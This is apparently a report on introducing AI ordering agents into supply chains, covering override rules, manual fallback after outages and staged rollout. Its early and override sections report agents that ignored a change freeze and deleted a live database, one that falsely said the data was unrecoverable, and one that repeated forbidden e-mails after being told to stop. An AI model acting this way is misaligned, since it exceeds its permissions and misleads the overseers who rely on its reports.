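In July 2025 an agent on Replit, a platform for building software with AI, deleted the live database of an app that the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was developing, even though he had ordered a freeze on changes. The agent then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it himself. Heise's *Artificial intelligence* adds that the app was a demonstration but that he lost about 100 hours of work.

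Replit had been using one database for previews, tests and live data, so an agent working on a draft could erase real records. The freeze was only an instruction that nothing in the software enforced. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced automatic separation of test and live databases, better recovery tools and a planning-only mode for the agent. A company that lets an agent try out new reorder rules likewise needs to have it work on a copy, separate from the real stock records.

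The cause of the second failure is disputed. In December 2025 Amazon's cloud business lost a tool that shows customers their costs, in one of its two regions in mainland China. The outage lasted 13 hours, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. The Financial Times reported that Amazon's programming agent, Kiro, had chosen to "delete and re-create the environment". Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem.

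The two accounts agree that a limit was missing. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December* quotes Amazon as saying that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Employees told the newspaper that the AI tools received the same permissions as their operator, and that the engineer did not need the second person's approval that would normally be required. Amazon says it has since added numerous safeguards. It argues, fairly, that a person could have made the same mistake, but that is one more reason to give agents their own accounts.

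Project Vend, the office shop where Claude sold tungsten cubes at a loss, had no enforced minimum price. Anthropic also let Claude issue discount codes, and Claude quoted prices for the cubes without checking their cost. When an employee questioned the discounts, Claude announced that it would end them, then offered them again within days. This kind of failure predates language models. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, mention pricing software that listed thousands of products at £0.01 and cost small sellers up to £100,000.

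For the second phase, the team made each item's purchase cost permanently visible to the agent and instructed it to research prices and delivery times before quoting. As before, the agent could not pay for anything itself, so a person checked every purchase. Weeks with losses largely disappeared, though newer models probably helped too. The team also added a second agent as manager, which approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic attributes the manager's blind spots partly to both agents running on the same model. The automated check in Claude Code did much better, probably because it only had to block destructive or unauthorised commands.

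Andon Labs, the company's partner in the shop, later opened a café in Stockholm with an agent called Mona in charge of stock. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the firm's account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona also ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 gloves. Such orders can be cheap enough to pass a spending cap. A limit on how many days' supply the agent may order would have caught the eggs, since the café could not use any.

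### Rules for overruling an agent

People who overrule software are often wrong. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020) found that managers at a car parts retailer reduced profit overall when they changed the software's decisions, but did better than the software on products whose sales were still growing. A 2009 study of four companies, cited in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, found that small adjustments to forecasts tended to make them worse and large ones tended to improve them. Perhaps people make large changes when they know something the software does not, and small ones out of habit.

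The rules should therefore make it easy to overrule an agent for a good reason and then check whether the reason was good. For each class of action, the firm should name one person who can overrule the agent, and a deputy. That person should not stand to gain from the decision. At Target Canada, some analysts improved their own scores by switching off automatic ordering. Anyone in the warehouse should be able to pause the agent, because a short pause does little harm while the safety stock lasts, but only the named person should restart it.

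A person who overrules an agent should record a reason specific enough for someone to check later, such as "New customer from 1 May, about four extra filters a day" rather than "looked low."

Every overruling also needs an end date. Suppose the planner raises the depot's reorder point from 50 to 100 filters for the new customer, who leaves in September. If nobody remembers to change it back, the depot carries 50 surplus filters indefinitely. If the change expires after 90 days, the reorder point returns to 50 unless the planner renews it.

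Proposals that wait for approval need a time limit too, and the firm should decide beforehand what happens when nobody answers. If approval for a filter reorder is late, the order can go ahead at the formula's quantity, as it does after a failed call to the model. An order for a safety-critical part should stay on hold while the request moves to the deputy.

The software has to enforce the planner's decision as a temporary guardrail. Otherwise, if a planner cancels an order for 40 filters because the workshop is about to close, the stock will still be below 50 the next morning and the agent will order again. Telling the agent to stop may not be enough, as the returning discounts in the office shop showed. Mona also sent official e-mails under an employee's name, and after staff told her to stop, she did it again under another employee's name.

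Once a month, someone other than the planner should compare what each overruling cost with what the agent's proposal would have cost, given the demand that followed. Counting how often the planner or the agent was right would be misleading. Suppose the agent proposes 40 filters and the planner orders 80 for a customer who may not come. If the customer stays away, the depot stores 40 extra filters for ten days at perhaps 2 cents each a day, which costs $8. If the customer comes, the planner has prevented 40 missed issues, worth $200 at $5 each. So the planner could be wrong 24 times out of 25 and still save the depot money.

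The reviewer also has to allow for demand that nobody recorded because the shelf was empty. After a few months, the firm can use the results to move actions between classes. If planners regularly beat the agent on new products, the agent should only advise on those. If planners regularly do worse than the agent on cheap, established items, the firm can widen the agent's limits. When staff override the same rule almost every day, as F-35 commanders did when they overrode ALIS to fly jets, the firm should change the rule.

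## Keeping people able to run the supply chain by hand

Planners can overrule an agent, or take over when it stops, only if they can still do the work themselves. They tend to lose that ability as agents improve, because they use it less often. An organisation may not notice the loss until its software fails, as it did at the shipping company Maersk in 2017 and at the American grocery distributor United Natural Foods (UNFI) in 2025.

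### Why good automation leaves people the hardest work

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, explains how automation can leave operators unprepared to take over. Designers tend to see operators as unreliable, so they automate every task they can specify. Operators keep the rest, which includes many emergencies. They therefore take over when something has already gone wrong, when they need more skill than usual but have had less practice than someone who runs the plant by hand.

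An experienced operator can move the output smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an operator who has only watched the controls for years may perform like an inexperienced one. A planner who is out of practice might make the same mistake as players in the beer game and order again because the last order has not arrived.

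Knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often. They learn which strategies work by trying them and seeing the result, so Bainbridge expected little from classroom courses alone. An operator also needs a picture of what the plant is doing now. Bainbridge mentions manual operators who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to form one, but someone who has to take over quickly must act without it.

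Automation can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it. Suppose the filter supplier's delivery time creeps up from 10 days to 16, and the agent raises its reorder point to match. The depot never runs short, so no planner has a reason to check the delivery time. If the agent then fails and a planner reorders at the old level of 50 filters, the depot needs 64 during the 16-day wait and runs 14 short.

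Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of supervisors would lack those skills. She concluded that, ironically, the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on training.

Supply chain planners have more time to solve problems than pilots do. Bainbridge thought people were impressive problem solvers when they weren't under time pressure, and the filter depot has two and a half days before its safety stock runs out. A planner who is out of practice can use that time to look things up, provided she has records to consult and can reach a supplier by phone.

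### Five ways to lose the fallback

Fallback capacity means the people, skills, data and stock that let an organisation keep working when the software is down or wrong. It can disappear in several ways, and each needs a different remedy.

| What disappears | How it usually happens | What goes wrong in an outage |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Planners watch orders and stop working them out | They order too much or too late |
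| Staff | Experienced people leave and the firm does not replace them | Too few people can handle the urgent orders |
| Stock | Managers cut stock because the software orders reliably | Shelves empty within days |
| Forms and offline data | The only list of stock and open orders is in the database | Nobody knows what is already on its way |
| Manual channels | Suppliers close their telephone and e-mail order desks | A correct order has nowhere to go |

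An organisation needs some of all five at once. Thirty skilled planners can order nothing if every supplier accepts only electronic orders.

Most of these losses look like savings when they happen. On 10 June 2025, UNFI (2025) told investors that it had cut its stock by more than three days' supply compared with the year before, while filling a larger share of orders. Four days earlier, it had shut down its entire network because of a cyberattack. Managers can see the savings from lower stock every quarter, but they don't know how many orders their staff could handle by hand unless someone tests it.

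### What doctors lost after working with AI

The best-known measurement of skill loss from AI comes from medicine. Doctors called endoscopists examine the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and some now use software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without this software at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after.

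The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations before and in 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6 percentage points with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that the examinations were not randomly assigned, so a different mix of patients, the season or some other trend could explain part of the fall. The review found no other study with direct evidence that clinicians lose skill this way.

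Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The team counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 millimetres or more.

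| Phase | Seven less experienced doctors | Six experienced doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 31.9% | 28.3% |
| With AI | 39.5% | 26.7% |
| After AI | 36.3% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. But the trial was too small to rule out a real loss of skill, since some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

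Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were using AI in other examinations during the same months, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it, so any loss of skill may fade once people work unaided again. That would be only partly reassuring for a supply chain, because people have to do the work by hand on the first day of an outage, before they have had time to regain their skills.

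Other studies are more encouraging. Pedersen and colleagues cite one by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unaided detection held steady after the software was introduced, but caution that the study ran for three years, long enough for doctors to improve anyway. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), which compared only six doctors, found that those who trained with AI did better in later independent work than those who trained without it.

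These results apply only loosely to planners. The doctors still did every examination themselves, and the software only pointed out possible polyps on the screen. A planner whose agent places the orders may go a year without calculating one, so she could lose more skill than the doctors did. But she might also lose less, because she can spend an hour on an order with a formula and a calculator, whereas a doctor has to spot a polyp quickly. Maintenance staff fall somewhere in between. They still fit parts by hand, but they may lose the ability to diagnose a fault or calculate a part's remaining life. The F-35 mechanics who kept spreadsheets beside ALIS probably preserved some of that ability without intending to.

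There seems to be no comparable study of planners or mechanics, so an organisation has to measure its own staff's skills. Every few months, it could have planners decide what to order using data from past weeks, without the agent's advice, and compare the cost of their orders with that of orders set by a simple formula. If the planners' costs rise relative to the formula's each time, they are losing the skill.

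### Maersk after NotPetya

In late June 2017, the destructive program NotPetya spread from Ukrainian tax-accounting software to about 7,000 companies, including the Danish shipping group Maersk, where it hit the container line, port terminals and freight-forwarding business. Maersk's chief executive, Søren Skou, said the attack made all the company's applications and data unavailable for a while, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article "Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million and disrupted operations" (2017).

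Maersk's ships ran normally, and the company lost no data permanently, but affected terminals could not move cargo for up to two days. The largest terminal in the Port of Los Angeles was closed from 27 June to 1 July. Staff organised the work through WhatsApp, Twitter and Post-it notes. A company spokeswoman said there was no benchmark for judging the response.

Meanwhile, the technicians reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 computers and 2,500 applications in ten days. The chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said that this would normally take six months. At Davos in January 2018, he said that volume had fallen only 20% and that staff had handled the other 80% by hand, according to Ti Insight. SecurityWeek notes the scale of that work, since he said a ship carrying 10,000 to 20,000 containers docked every 15 minutes.

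The 80% is a round figure that the chairman gave half a year later, and it leaves out the period after the computers came back. A 20% drop for ten days is a loss of two days' normal volume. Maersk's *Interim Report Q3 2017* (2017) attributes a 2.5% fall in the container line's volume over the quarter to the recovery from the attack, which is about 2.3 days' worth. But the world market grew by 5% that quarter, and if the line would otherwise have grown as fast, it lost nearly seven days' worth.

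Skou said business was back to normal after two weeks, but Maersk (2017) later told investors that the attack had hurt it severely in July and into August. It estimated the total cost at $250 million to $300 million and, according to Fox Business' *Maersk Slides to 3Q Net Loss After Booking Impairment Charge*, expected no effect in the fourth quarter.

### UNFI after June 2025

UNFI delivers food to about 30,000 locations in North America, and Whole Foods is one of its major customers. UNFI noticed an intruder on Thursday 5 June 2025 and shut down its network the next day. The shutdown also hampered manual work. An unnamed person cited by Carrier Management (2025) said that managers could not call staff to tell them to stay home, because the systems were down. Some forklift drivers came in on Sunday and prepared shipments with pen and paper.

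On 10 June UNFI said that it was shipping "on a limited basis" and declined to give a percentage. It prioritized fresh food, which spoils, and other wholesalers supplied some of its customers. National Co+op Grocers, a group of food co-ops, asked UNFI to keep sending at least the best-selling products. Shops tracked deliveries on paper, according to The Record. Even so, The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Cyberattack on grocery wholesaler empties shelves at some Twin Cities stores* (2025) describes a Minneapolis co-op with sparse shelves and signs that blamed a supply chain disruption.

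UNFI (2025) stated that the vast majority of its distribution centres were shipping and receiving goods by 13 June. Electronic ordering returned on 16 June, ten days after the shutdown, and the other core systems were back by 26 June. Deliveries were close to normal by mid-July. Customers who ordered electronically recovered a little sooner than other customers, according to *United Natural Foods, Inc. Special Call* (2025).

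MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics (2025) describes UNFI's fulfilment systems as halted for almost ten days, but the sales figures show that deliveries did not stop completely. UNFI (2025) reported sales of $7.7 billion for the 13-week quarter and estimated that the attack had cost it another $400 million in sales. Normal sales would therefore have been about $89 million a day, and a complete ten-day stop would have cost about $890 million.

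Based on the same figures, UNFI kept roughly 55% of its normal sales if it lost all $400 million in the first ten days, or roughly 78% if the losses were spread over the 20 days until the core systems returned.

UNFI estimated the pre-tax cost at $65 million to $75 million, made up of $40 million to $50 million from lost sales, about $20 million for manual work and spoiled food, and about $5 million for outside experts. It expected insurance to cover the recovery costs. It also postponed a new customer's start by about 60 days.

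Manual work seems to have been worth its cost. If we again assume that all the losses fell in the first ten days, UNFI still sold $490 million of goods in that time. Losing $400 million of sales reduced operating profit by up to $50 million. At the same ratio, losing the other $490 million would have reduced it by about another $60 million, three times the extra cost of manual work and spoilage. This estimate overstates the benefit of manual work, since some systems came back before the tenth day.

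| | Maersk, 2017 | UNFI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What still worked | Ships at sea, messaging apps | Paper picking, deliveries on a limited scale |
| Volume kept | About 80%, by the chairman's account | About 55% to 78%, estimated from sales |
| Main systems back | 10 days | 10 days for ordering, 20 for the rest |
| Cost | $250 million to $300 million | $65 million to $75 million before tax |

Maersk may have kept more partly because its cargo was already moving, whereas a shop selling fresh food needs new orders every morning.

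Both companies relied on staff who still had the kind of skill that Bainbridge expected later generations to lack. Maersk's staff in 2017 had used conventional software, which left many decisions to them, and the accounts of UNFI's recovery do not mention AI agents. A firm whose agents have placed its orders for five years cannot count on handling 80% of its volume by hand.

### How long the backlog lasts

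Disruption continues after an outage ends, until the backlog is cleared. Suppose a distributor handles 10,000 order lines a day, where a line is one product on one order. Its staff can process 2,500 a day by hand, and the software is down for five days. Each day adds 7,500 unprocessed lines, so the backlog reaches 37,500. When the software returns, new orders still arrive at 10,000 a day. If the warehouse can run 25% above normal, it clears 2,500 old lines a day and needs 15 more days to catch up.

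In general, with the capacities as shares of normal volume:

days to catch up = days of outage × (1 − manual capacity) ÷ spare capacity

| Case | Backlog (lines) | Days to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 37,500 | 15 |
| Manual capacity halved to 1,250 lines | 43,750 | 17.5 |
| Manual capacity doubled to 5,000 lines | 25,000 | 10 |
| Spare capacity doubled to 50% | 37,500 | 7.5 |
| Outage of ten days | 75,000 | 30 |

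Doubling the spare capacity shortens the recovery more than doubling the manual capacity does. But spare capacity helps only after the software is back, and customers also need food or parts during the outage. Customers may also order extra to refill their shelves. If they order 10% more than usual, the warehouse has only 1,500 lines a day to spare and takes 25 days to catch up.

The order in which staff fill lines matters as much as their speed. If they fill lines in order of arrival, the longest wait is 3.75 days, which would exhaust the filter depot's safety stock. If 2,000 of each day's lines are urgent and staff fill those first, every urgent line goes out the same day, but the longest wait for the others rises to about 4.7 days. Staff need a list of urgent items before the outage, because sorting 10,000 lines by hand would take up the time they need to fill them.

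The formula assumes that customers wait. Many of a wholesaler's customers will buy elsewhere, so part of the backlog becomes lost sales. A squadron that needs an F-35 part usually has no other supplier, so its request stays in the queue and the jet remains grounded.

### A yearly plan for the fallback

The plan needs a target length of outage, and ten days is reasonable for a serious attack. Maersk took ten days to reinstall its systems and UNFI took ten days to restore electronic ordering, though some of Blue Yonder's customers waited three weeks. The newest large case is Ahold Delhaize, the Dutch owner of American chains including Food Lion and Stop & Shop. A cyber incident in October disrupted its distribution centres, online orders and in-store prices, but its stores stayed open (Martin, 2026, *Cyber incident hits grocery stores in US, Netherlands and Belgium*). More than a week later,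 the company had restored many European websites and apps but expected its American online brands to need several more days (Arghire, 2026, *Ahold Delhaize Restoring Services Disrupted by Cyberattack*).

A failure of the agents alone is easier to handle than a failure of the whole network. If the model provider is down but the database works, planners can place orders through the usual screens, and a second provider's agent may be able to take over. If the whole network is down, planners also need paper, telephones and offline data. The firm should practise for both kinds of failure.

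#### Staff

If one person can process 100 lines a day by hand, processing 2,500 lines a day takes 25 people. If one in five is absent on a typical day, the firm needs about 32 trained people. They can spend most of their time on other work, such as handling the exceptions that agents pass on. If 15% of them leave each year, the firm has to train about five replacements a year.

#### Offline copies

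Every day, a clerk or a scheduled task should save the stock by location, the open orders, the list of urgent items and the reorder points the agent is currently using. The copy should be on a computer that is off the network, because malware like NotPetya spreads through networks. The company should also print a list of telephone numbers for staff, suppliers and carriers. Such a list would have helped UNFI's managers. The copies contain prices and stock levels, so they should be kept in a locked cabinet.

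Suppliers and customers also have to be able to use the fallback. The firm can agree on a telephone or e-mail order format with its most important suppliers, then send each of them one real order that way every year. If a supplier has closed its order desk, the firm will probably find out on the first attempt.

#### Drills

Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. A planner could spend an hour a month ordering a few real items without the agent. At the next session, she should see how those orders turned out so that she can learn from them. Once a year, the team should work for a day with only the offline copies and the telephone, starting with one group of products in a quiet week.

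No drill can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies. She considered a very simple simulator adequate for learning a system's basic behaviour. For planners, a beer game that uses the firm's own delivery times would be enough. In each drill, the firm should record how many lines people process in an hour and how many they get wrong, so that the 2,500 in the plan is based on measurement.

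A manual drill should end with staff entering the paper transactions into the system before the agents restart. Otherwise the record will still count every filter the depot issued on paper as in stock, and the agent will reorder too late.

#### Stock

In the worst case, the depot's stock falls to the reorder point on the first day of a ten-day outage and nobody orders by hand. The depot then needs 40 more filters than usual, and its safety stock covers 10 of them. Holding another 30 would cost about $220 a year, at 2 cents a filter per day. Holding one more spare of a $76,000 F-35 part would cost about $7,600 a year, if annual storage and capital costs come to a tenth of its price. The firm should therefore hold extra stock of cheap items and keep people able to order expensive ones by telephone.

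Extra stock helps during a failure only if it is already past the point that failed. Three more days' supply in UNFI's warehouses would have done little for the shops, because the problem was getting goods out. An armed force that expects to lose its network should hold the extra parts with the units that use them.

#### What it costs

Suppose staff time costs $45 an hour and the firm holds $500,000 of extra stock.

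| Item | Basis | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | 32 people, 20 hours each | $28,800 |
| Training replacements | 5 people, 40 hours each | $9,000 |
| Offline copies | 4 hours a week | $9,360 |
| Extra stock | 10% of $500,000 | $50,000 |
| Total | | $97,160 |

### When drills are not worth the money

Managers may object that the plan is wasted in a year without an outage. In the example, staff working by hand for ten days process 25,000 lines. If each line would otherwise be lost and earns $25 in profit, they save $625,000. The plan then pays for itself if the chance of such an outage is above about 16% a year, or roughly one every six years, which is a high threshold for one firm. Without the extra stock, the plan costs about $47,000 and the threshold falls to 7.5%.

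The smaller plan may therefore be enough for a distributor whose customers can easily buy elsewhere. The full plan is easier to justify for a hospital's supplier or an air force, because the loss from a missing part is much greater than the profit on it. Drills also reveal hidden dependencies, a benefit this calculation leaves out.

People often did the job worse than the software, which is another objection to keeping them in practice. Bainbridge took it for granted that firms install automatic control because it does the job better, and several of the student teams in the beer game ran up enormous costs. But in an outage no orders go out without a planner, so even a mediocre one helps. She does not have to forecast well either. A printed card can give her the same rule the software uses, such as ordering 40 filters when the shelf is down to 50, so she mainly needs practice in counting,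 prioritising and reaching the supplier.

The objection is stronger when drills use live orders, because people working by hand are slower and make mistakes that affect real customers. Limiting the monthly practice to cheap items and checking the quantities against a formula before orders go out keeps the harm small.

Some tasks do not need a manual fallback. Bainbridge advised letting a process shut down when doing so is simple and cheap. If an agent compares freight quotes for next month's shipments, the firm can stop it for ten days and lose little, so nobody needs to practise doing the comparison by hand.

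## Introducing agents in stages and being able to go back

An organisation whose staff can still place orders by hand can introduce an agent gradually, because people can take the work back if the agent does badly. It should keep the old software in use for the same reason, until the new arrangement has met an agreed standard. The F-35 programme has had to change gradually, since squadrons fly every day and need ALIS while engineers build its successor.

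### The slow replacement of ALIS

In January 2020 the Pentagon announced that ODIN would replace ALIS. Two months later, GAO found that officials still disagreed about basic points. Air Force officials wanted to host the system in the cloud, with squadrons connecting over Wi-Fi and keeping local servers mainly for deployments. Some officials in the Joint Program Office said that security rules and poor connections limited how much of the system could move to the cloud, and some partner countries doubted that their governments would accept a cloud system.

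The Pentagon also had not decided who would run the development. Lockheed Martin argued that it was best placed to modernise its own software. Pentagon officials wanted a larger role, but they had trouble getting the ALIS source code from the company. Acquisition Talk's *F-35's ALIS software updates, indecision, culture clash* quotes GAO's account of two rival projects. The Air Force's Mad Hatter team was writing new applications quickly, while officials on the ALIS Next project warned that some of Mad Hatter's tools would make it harder to change contractors later. The Air Force hoped to move a first squadron to ODIN in autumn 2021.

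The Pentagon began replacing the hardware before it published its strategy for the redesign, including goals and risks, in November 2021.

#### New servers first

The hardware change went well. In late summer 2020, testers at a naval test base ran the version of ALIS that squadrons were already using on the new squadron server, and the server supported two weeks of live test flights, according to Edwards AFB's *Team Edwards helps pave way for new F-35 ODIN hardware*. A Marine Corps test squadron in Arizona then used it for 30 days. DVIDS's *F-35 Joint Program Office begins deployment of new logistics hardware* reports that by summer 2021 one squadron in each US service had one of the new servers. The F-35 Joint Program Office says it finished installing the first 14 in January 2022, on schedule and within budget.

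The new server fits in two cases that together weigh about 140 pounds, while the old equipment could weigh more than 800. ALIS runs about twice as fast on it, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin to handle logistics and mission planning software for F-35* (2026). Since each squadron kept its familiar software, a new fault after installation most likely came from the server. The server can run ALIS and ODIN, so installing it did not commit a squadron to software that did not exist yet.

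#### Software that kept slipping

In its fiscal 2023 budget documents, the Air Force planned to start installing ODIN software in 2023, according to Defense Daily's *ODIN Logistics Software for F-35 to Reach Field Next Year*. The start was later delayed until 2025, according to Defense Daily's *Start of F-35 ODIN Software Fielding to Squadrons Delayed Until 2025*.

The programme originally planned to repackage all of ALIS in one update and move it to the new servers without adding functions. In February 2024 the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, DOT&E (2024), reported that this had not happened. Mechanics had faster equipment, but many of the old faults remained. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, which covers the year to September 2024, describes a new plan to move the software in smaller releases every six months while adding functions that users had long requested.

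Small releases limit how much can go wrong at once, but developers learn little from each one if the releases overlap. Each ODIN release takes about 18 months to develop, and three are under way at any time. The first of these was due in the summer of 2025, when the second would have been about six months from release and the third already in development. Complaints about the first would have come too late to change much in the second.

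The F-35 programme had earlier planned a new version of its flight software every six months, and DOT&E found that the pace was unsustainable and had delayed new functions. Changes in one version often disrupted functions that had worked in the previous one. The programme moved to a 12-month cycle, but the next version was still late. ODIN may do better, since it does not need flight tests, but it still needs enough testers. In fiscal 2025 the F-35 test team carried out only three of nine planned cybersecurity tests, mainly because it had lost staff, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*.

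#### What squadrons run in 2026

Most squadrons are probably running ALIS software on ODIN servers. The last planned version of ALIS began to reach them in June 2024 and was due everywhere between July and November 2025. ODIN servers were due to replace the remaining old servers of the most common type by the end of September 2025. In its report for the year ending that month, DOT&E still describes ALIS as the system that manages maintenance. It recommends correcting security faults in ALIS before moving the software to ODIN, and does not say whether the first ODIN release went out.

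The contracts also suggest that the move from ALIS to ODIN is unfinished. In February 2026 the US Navy gave Lockheed Martin a $47.6 million order to continue developing both systems until December. Another contract change, worth $250 million and awarded without competition, runs to August 2027, according to Defence Blog's *Lockheed secures $250M for F-35 digital infrastructure*. Some squadrons may have early ODIN releases, but there seems to be no public confirmation that any squadron has stopped using ALIS.

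Replacing a system slowly means paying for both the old one and the new one. In September 2019 officials decided to stop issuing major upgrades to ALIS, but the version that began to arrive in 2024 was a major upgrade because the underlying operating systems and databases had become obsolete and insecure. An organisation that keeps its old ordering software as a safeguard should budget for security updates until it switches the software off.

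### A standard to judge the new system by

In 2014 GAO recommended that the Pentagon define how well ALIS should perform, with targets based on real operations and users' needs. In 2020 the testers told GAO they still had no such standard. They could only check whether each version performed better than the last, for instance by timing how long a screen took to load.

A test that only compares each version with the previous one can approve every version of a system that never becomes good enough. Suppose a screen takes 60 seconds to load and each new version is 10% faster. After five versions it takes about 35 seconds, and all five have passed. If a mechanic on the flight line needs the answer in 10 seconds, every version is too slow, but nobody recorded that requirement, so the test doesn't include it.

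The 2021 strategy still aimed to make each version better than the last, and it acknowledged that ALIS could not collect data on its own effect on the fleet. In April 2026, more than 11 years after the recommendation, the Pentagon showed GAO a process for measuring ODIN that includes targets for how quickly users can complete certain maintenance tasks. GAO accepted this and closed its recommendations, but the measures will be useful only if the programme delays releases that miss the targets.

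With agents, comparing versions is riskier, because a model update can also make things worse. If a company accepts any update that raises costs by no more than 2%, ten updates could raise them by 22%. The company needs a fixed standard, written before the first trial. For the filter depot, it might read as follows:

- The depot fills at least 95% of requests from stock.
- Filters on the shelf and on order never exceed 30 days' supply.
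- Ordering and storage together cost no more than they would with the simple formula.
- Serious errors occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 decisions.

The last line needs a definition of a serious error, such as an order that would cost more than $1,000 to undo or one that leaves a vehicle without a safety-critical part. Managers should agree on the definition in advance, because after an expensive mistake someone will usually have a reason to call it minor.

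### Two attempts to change everything at once

The US Air Force began work in 2004 on the Expeditionary Combat Support System, which was to replace more than 200 older logistics systems with one commercial package. It cancelled the project in November 2012 after spending about $1.03 billion. Finishing a quarter of the planned functions would have cost about another $1.1 billion and taken until 2020. In a 2014 report, the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations blamed the Air Force for not redesigning its procedures to fit the software and for not understanding the systems it meant to replace. The project also had six programme managers in eight years.

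The chocolate maker Hershey did switch to its new ordering, planning and customer software, but at the worst time of year. It had compressed a four-year project costing about $112 million into 30 months, partly to be ready for the year 2000. The software was due in April 1999 but went live in July, as shops were placing their Halloween orders. Hershey could not deliver about $100 million worth of sweets, most of which it had in stock. Its third-quarter sales fell by about 12% and its profit by about 19%. CIO magazine later traced part of the trouble to temporary storage rooms that staff used before the holidays but nobody had entered in the new system.

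The Air Force lost far more money than Hershey, but its bases kept receiving parts because the old systems were still running. Hershey had already moved its orders to the new software when the problems appeared, so they affected its customers immediately.

Companies do have reasons to switch everything at once. When half the warehouses use a new database and half the old one, someone has to build temporary links between them, and those links can fail too. This argument is weaker for agents, because an agent normally works on top of the existing system of record. A company can start an agent on a single product at a single depot and leave everything else unchanged. It should avoid replacing the database at the same time, or it won't know which change caused a fault.

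### Four stages for an agent

| Stage | Conditions for starting | What to measure | When to step back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow: the agent records its orders but sends none | The stock records pass a count, and the agent did at least as well as the formula in simulation | Cost against the formula, and serious errors | Its orders would have cost more than the formula's |
| Advise: a planner sees each proposal and decides | 3,000 shadow decisions with no serious error, over at least three delivery cycles | Errors before the planner's corrections, and planted errors that planners catch | The error rate exceeds the standard, or planners stop catching planted errors |
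| Act within limits at one site | 3,000 proposals with no serious error, a rehearsed return, and staff who can order by hand | Requests filled, stock held, orders blocked by the cap | Two serious errors in 3,000 decisions, failed stock counts, or an untested model change |
| Extend to more sites | A full quarter at the first site within the standard, including a busy period | The same, for each site separately | One site fails: that site returns. Two fail in the same way: all return |

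#### Shadow

The old method stays in use for real orders while the agent records the orders it would have placed, so the agent's mistakes don't affect supply. Staff should judge the agent's orders against the demand that followed, not by how closely they match the planner's.

Shadow running hides errors that build up. Suppose the agent proposes 44 filters every ten days, although the depot uses only 40. Each proposal looks harmless, and stock stays normal because someone else places the real orders. If the agent were placing the orders and failed to correct itself, the depot would have 146 surplus filters after a year, more than a month's supply. Shadow running also doesn't show how suppliers would react to the agent's orders, so the chain-wide simulation has to come first.

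#### Advise

At this stage the company finds out how the agent and the planners work together. Staff should count all of the agent's errors, including those that planners correct, because a careful planner can make a poor agent look ready to work alone. A high acceptance rate is also weak evidence that the agent works well if planners have stopped reading its proposals.

One inexpensive check is to hide the agent's proposal for a random tenth of the items until the planner has decided how much to order. If planners order 40 units when they cannot see the proposal and 60 when the agent suggests 60, they are following the agent, and their approval adds little protection.

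#### Act within limits at one site

The first site should be typical enough that its results apply elsewhere, and close enough to another depot to borrow stock. A similar site that keeps the old method serves as a comparison. If both run short in the same week, the supplier is probably the cause.

Hershey's experience suggests introducing the agent just after the busiest season, which leaves most of a year to find problems before the next one. But an agent that works well in quiet months may still fail in busy ones, so it should work through a busy period at this site before the company extends its use.

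The limits can widen in steps. An agent might start with items under $50 and orders of up to ten days' supply, and keep those limits until its first orders have arrived and staff have used some of the items. That takes about three weeks at the filter depot, but most of a year for aircraft parts that take six months to arrive.

#### Extend

The F-35 programme installed its new server in one squadron, then in three, then in 14. A company with 30 depots could introduce an agent at one depot, then three, then ten, then all of them. Each new site should begin with a stock count and a few weeks of shadow running, because its records may be worse than those at the first site. Introducing the agent in stages also limits the damage from a fault in the model itself.

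### How many decisions are enough

If an agent makes a serious error in 1 of every 1,000 decisions, the chance that it makes none in *n* decisions is 0.999ⁿ, or about 5% for 3,000 decisions. A company that sees 3,000 decisions in a row without a serious error can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. For other rates, the number of error-free decisions needed is about 3 divided by the rate the company wants to rule out.

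A rate of 1 in 1,000 is not very demanding, since a depot that places 1,000 orders a day could still have about one serious error every day. To be confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the depot would need 300,000 decisions without a serious error, which would take 300 days. Few organisations could collect enough evidence for safety-critical parts, which is another reason to have a qualified person release those parts.

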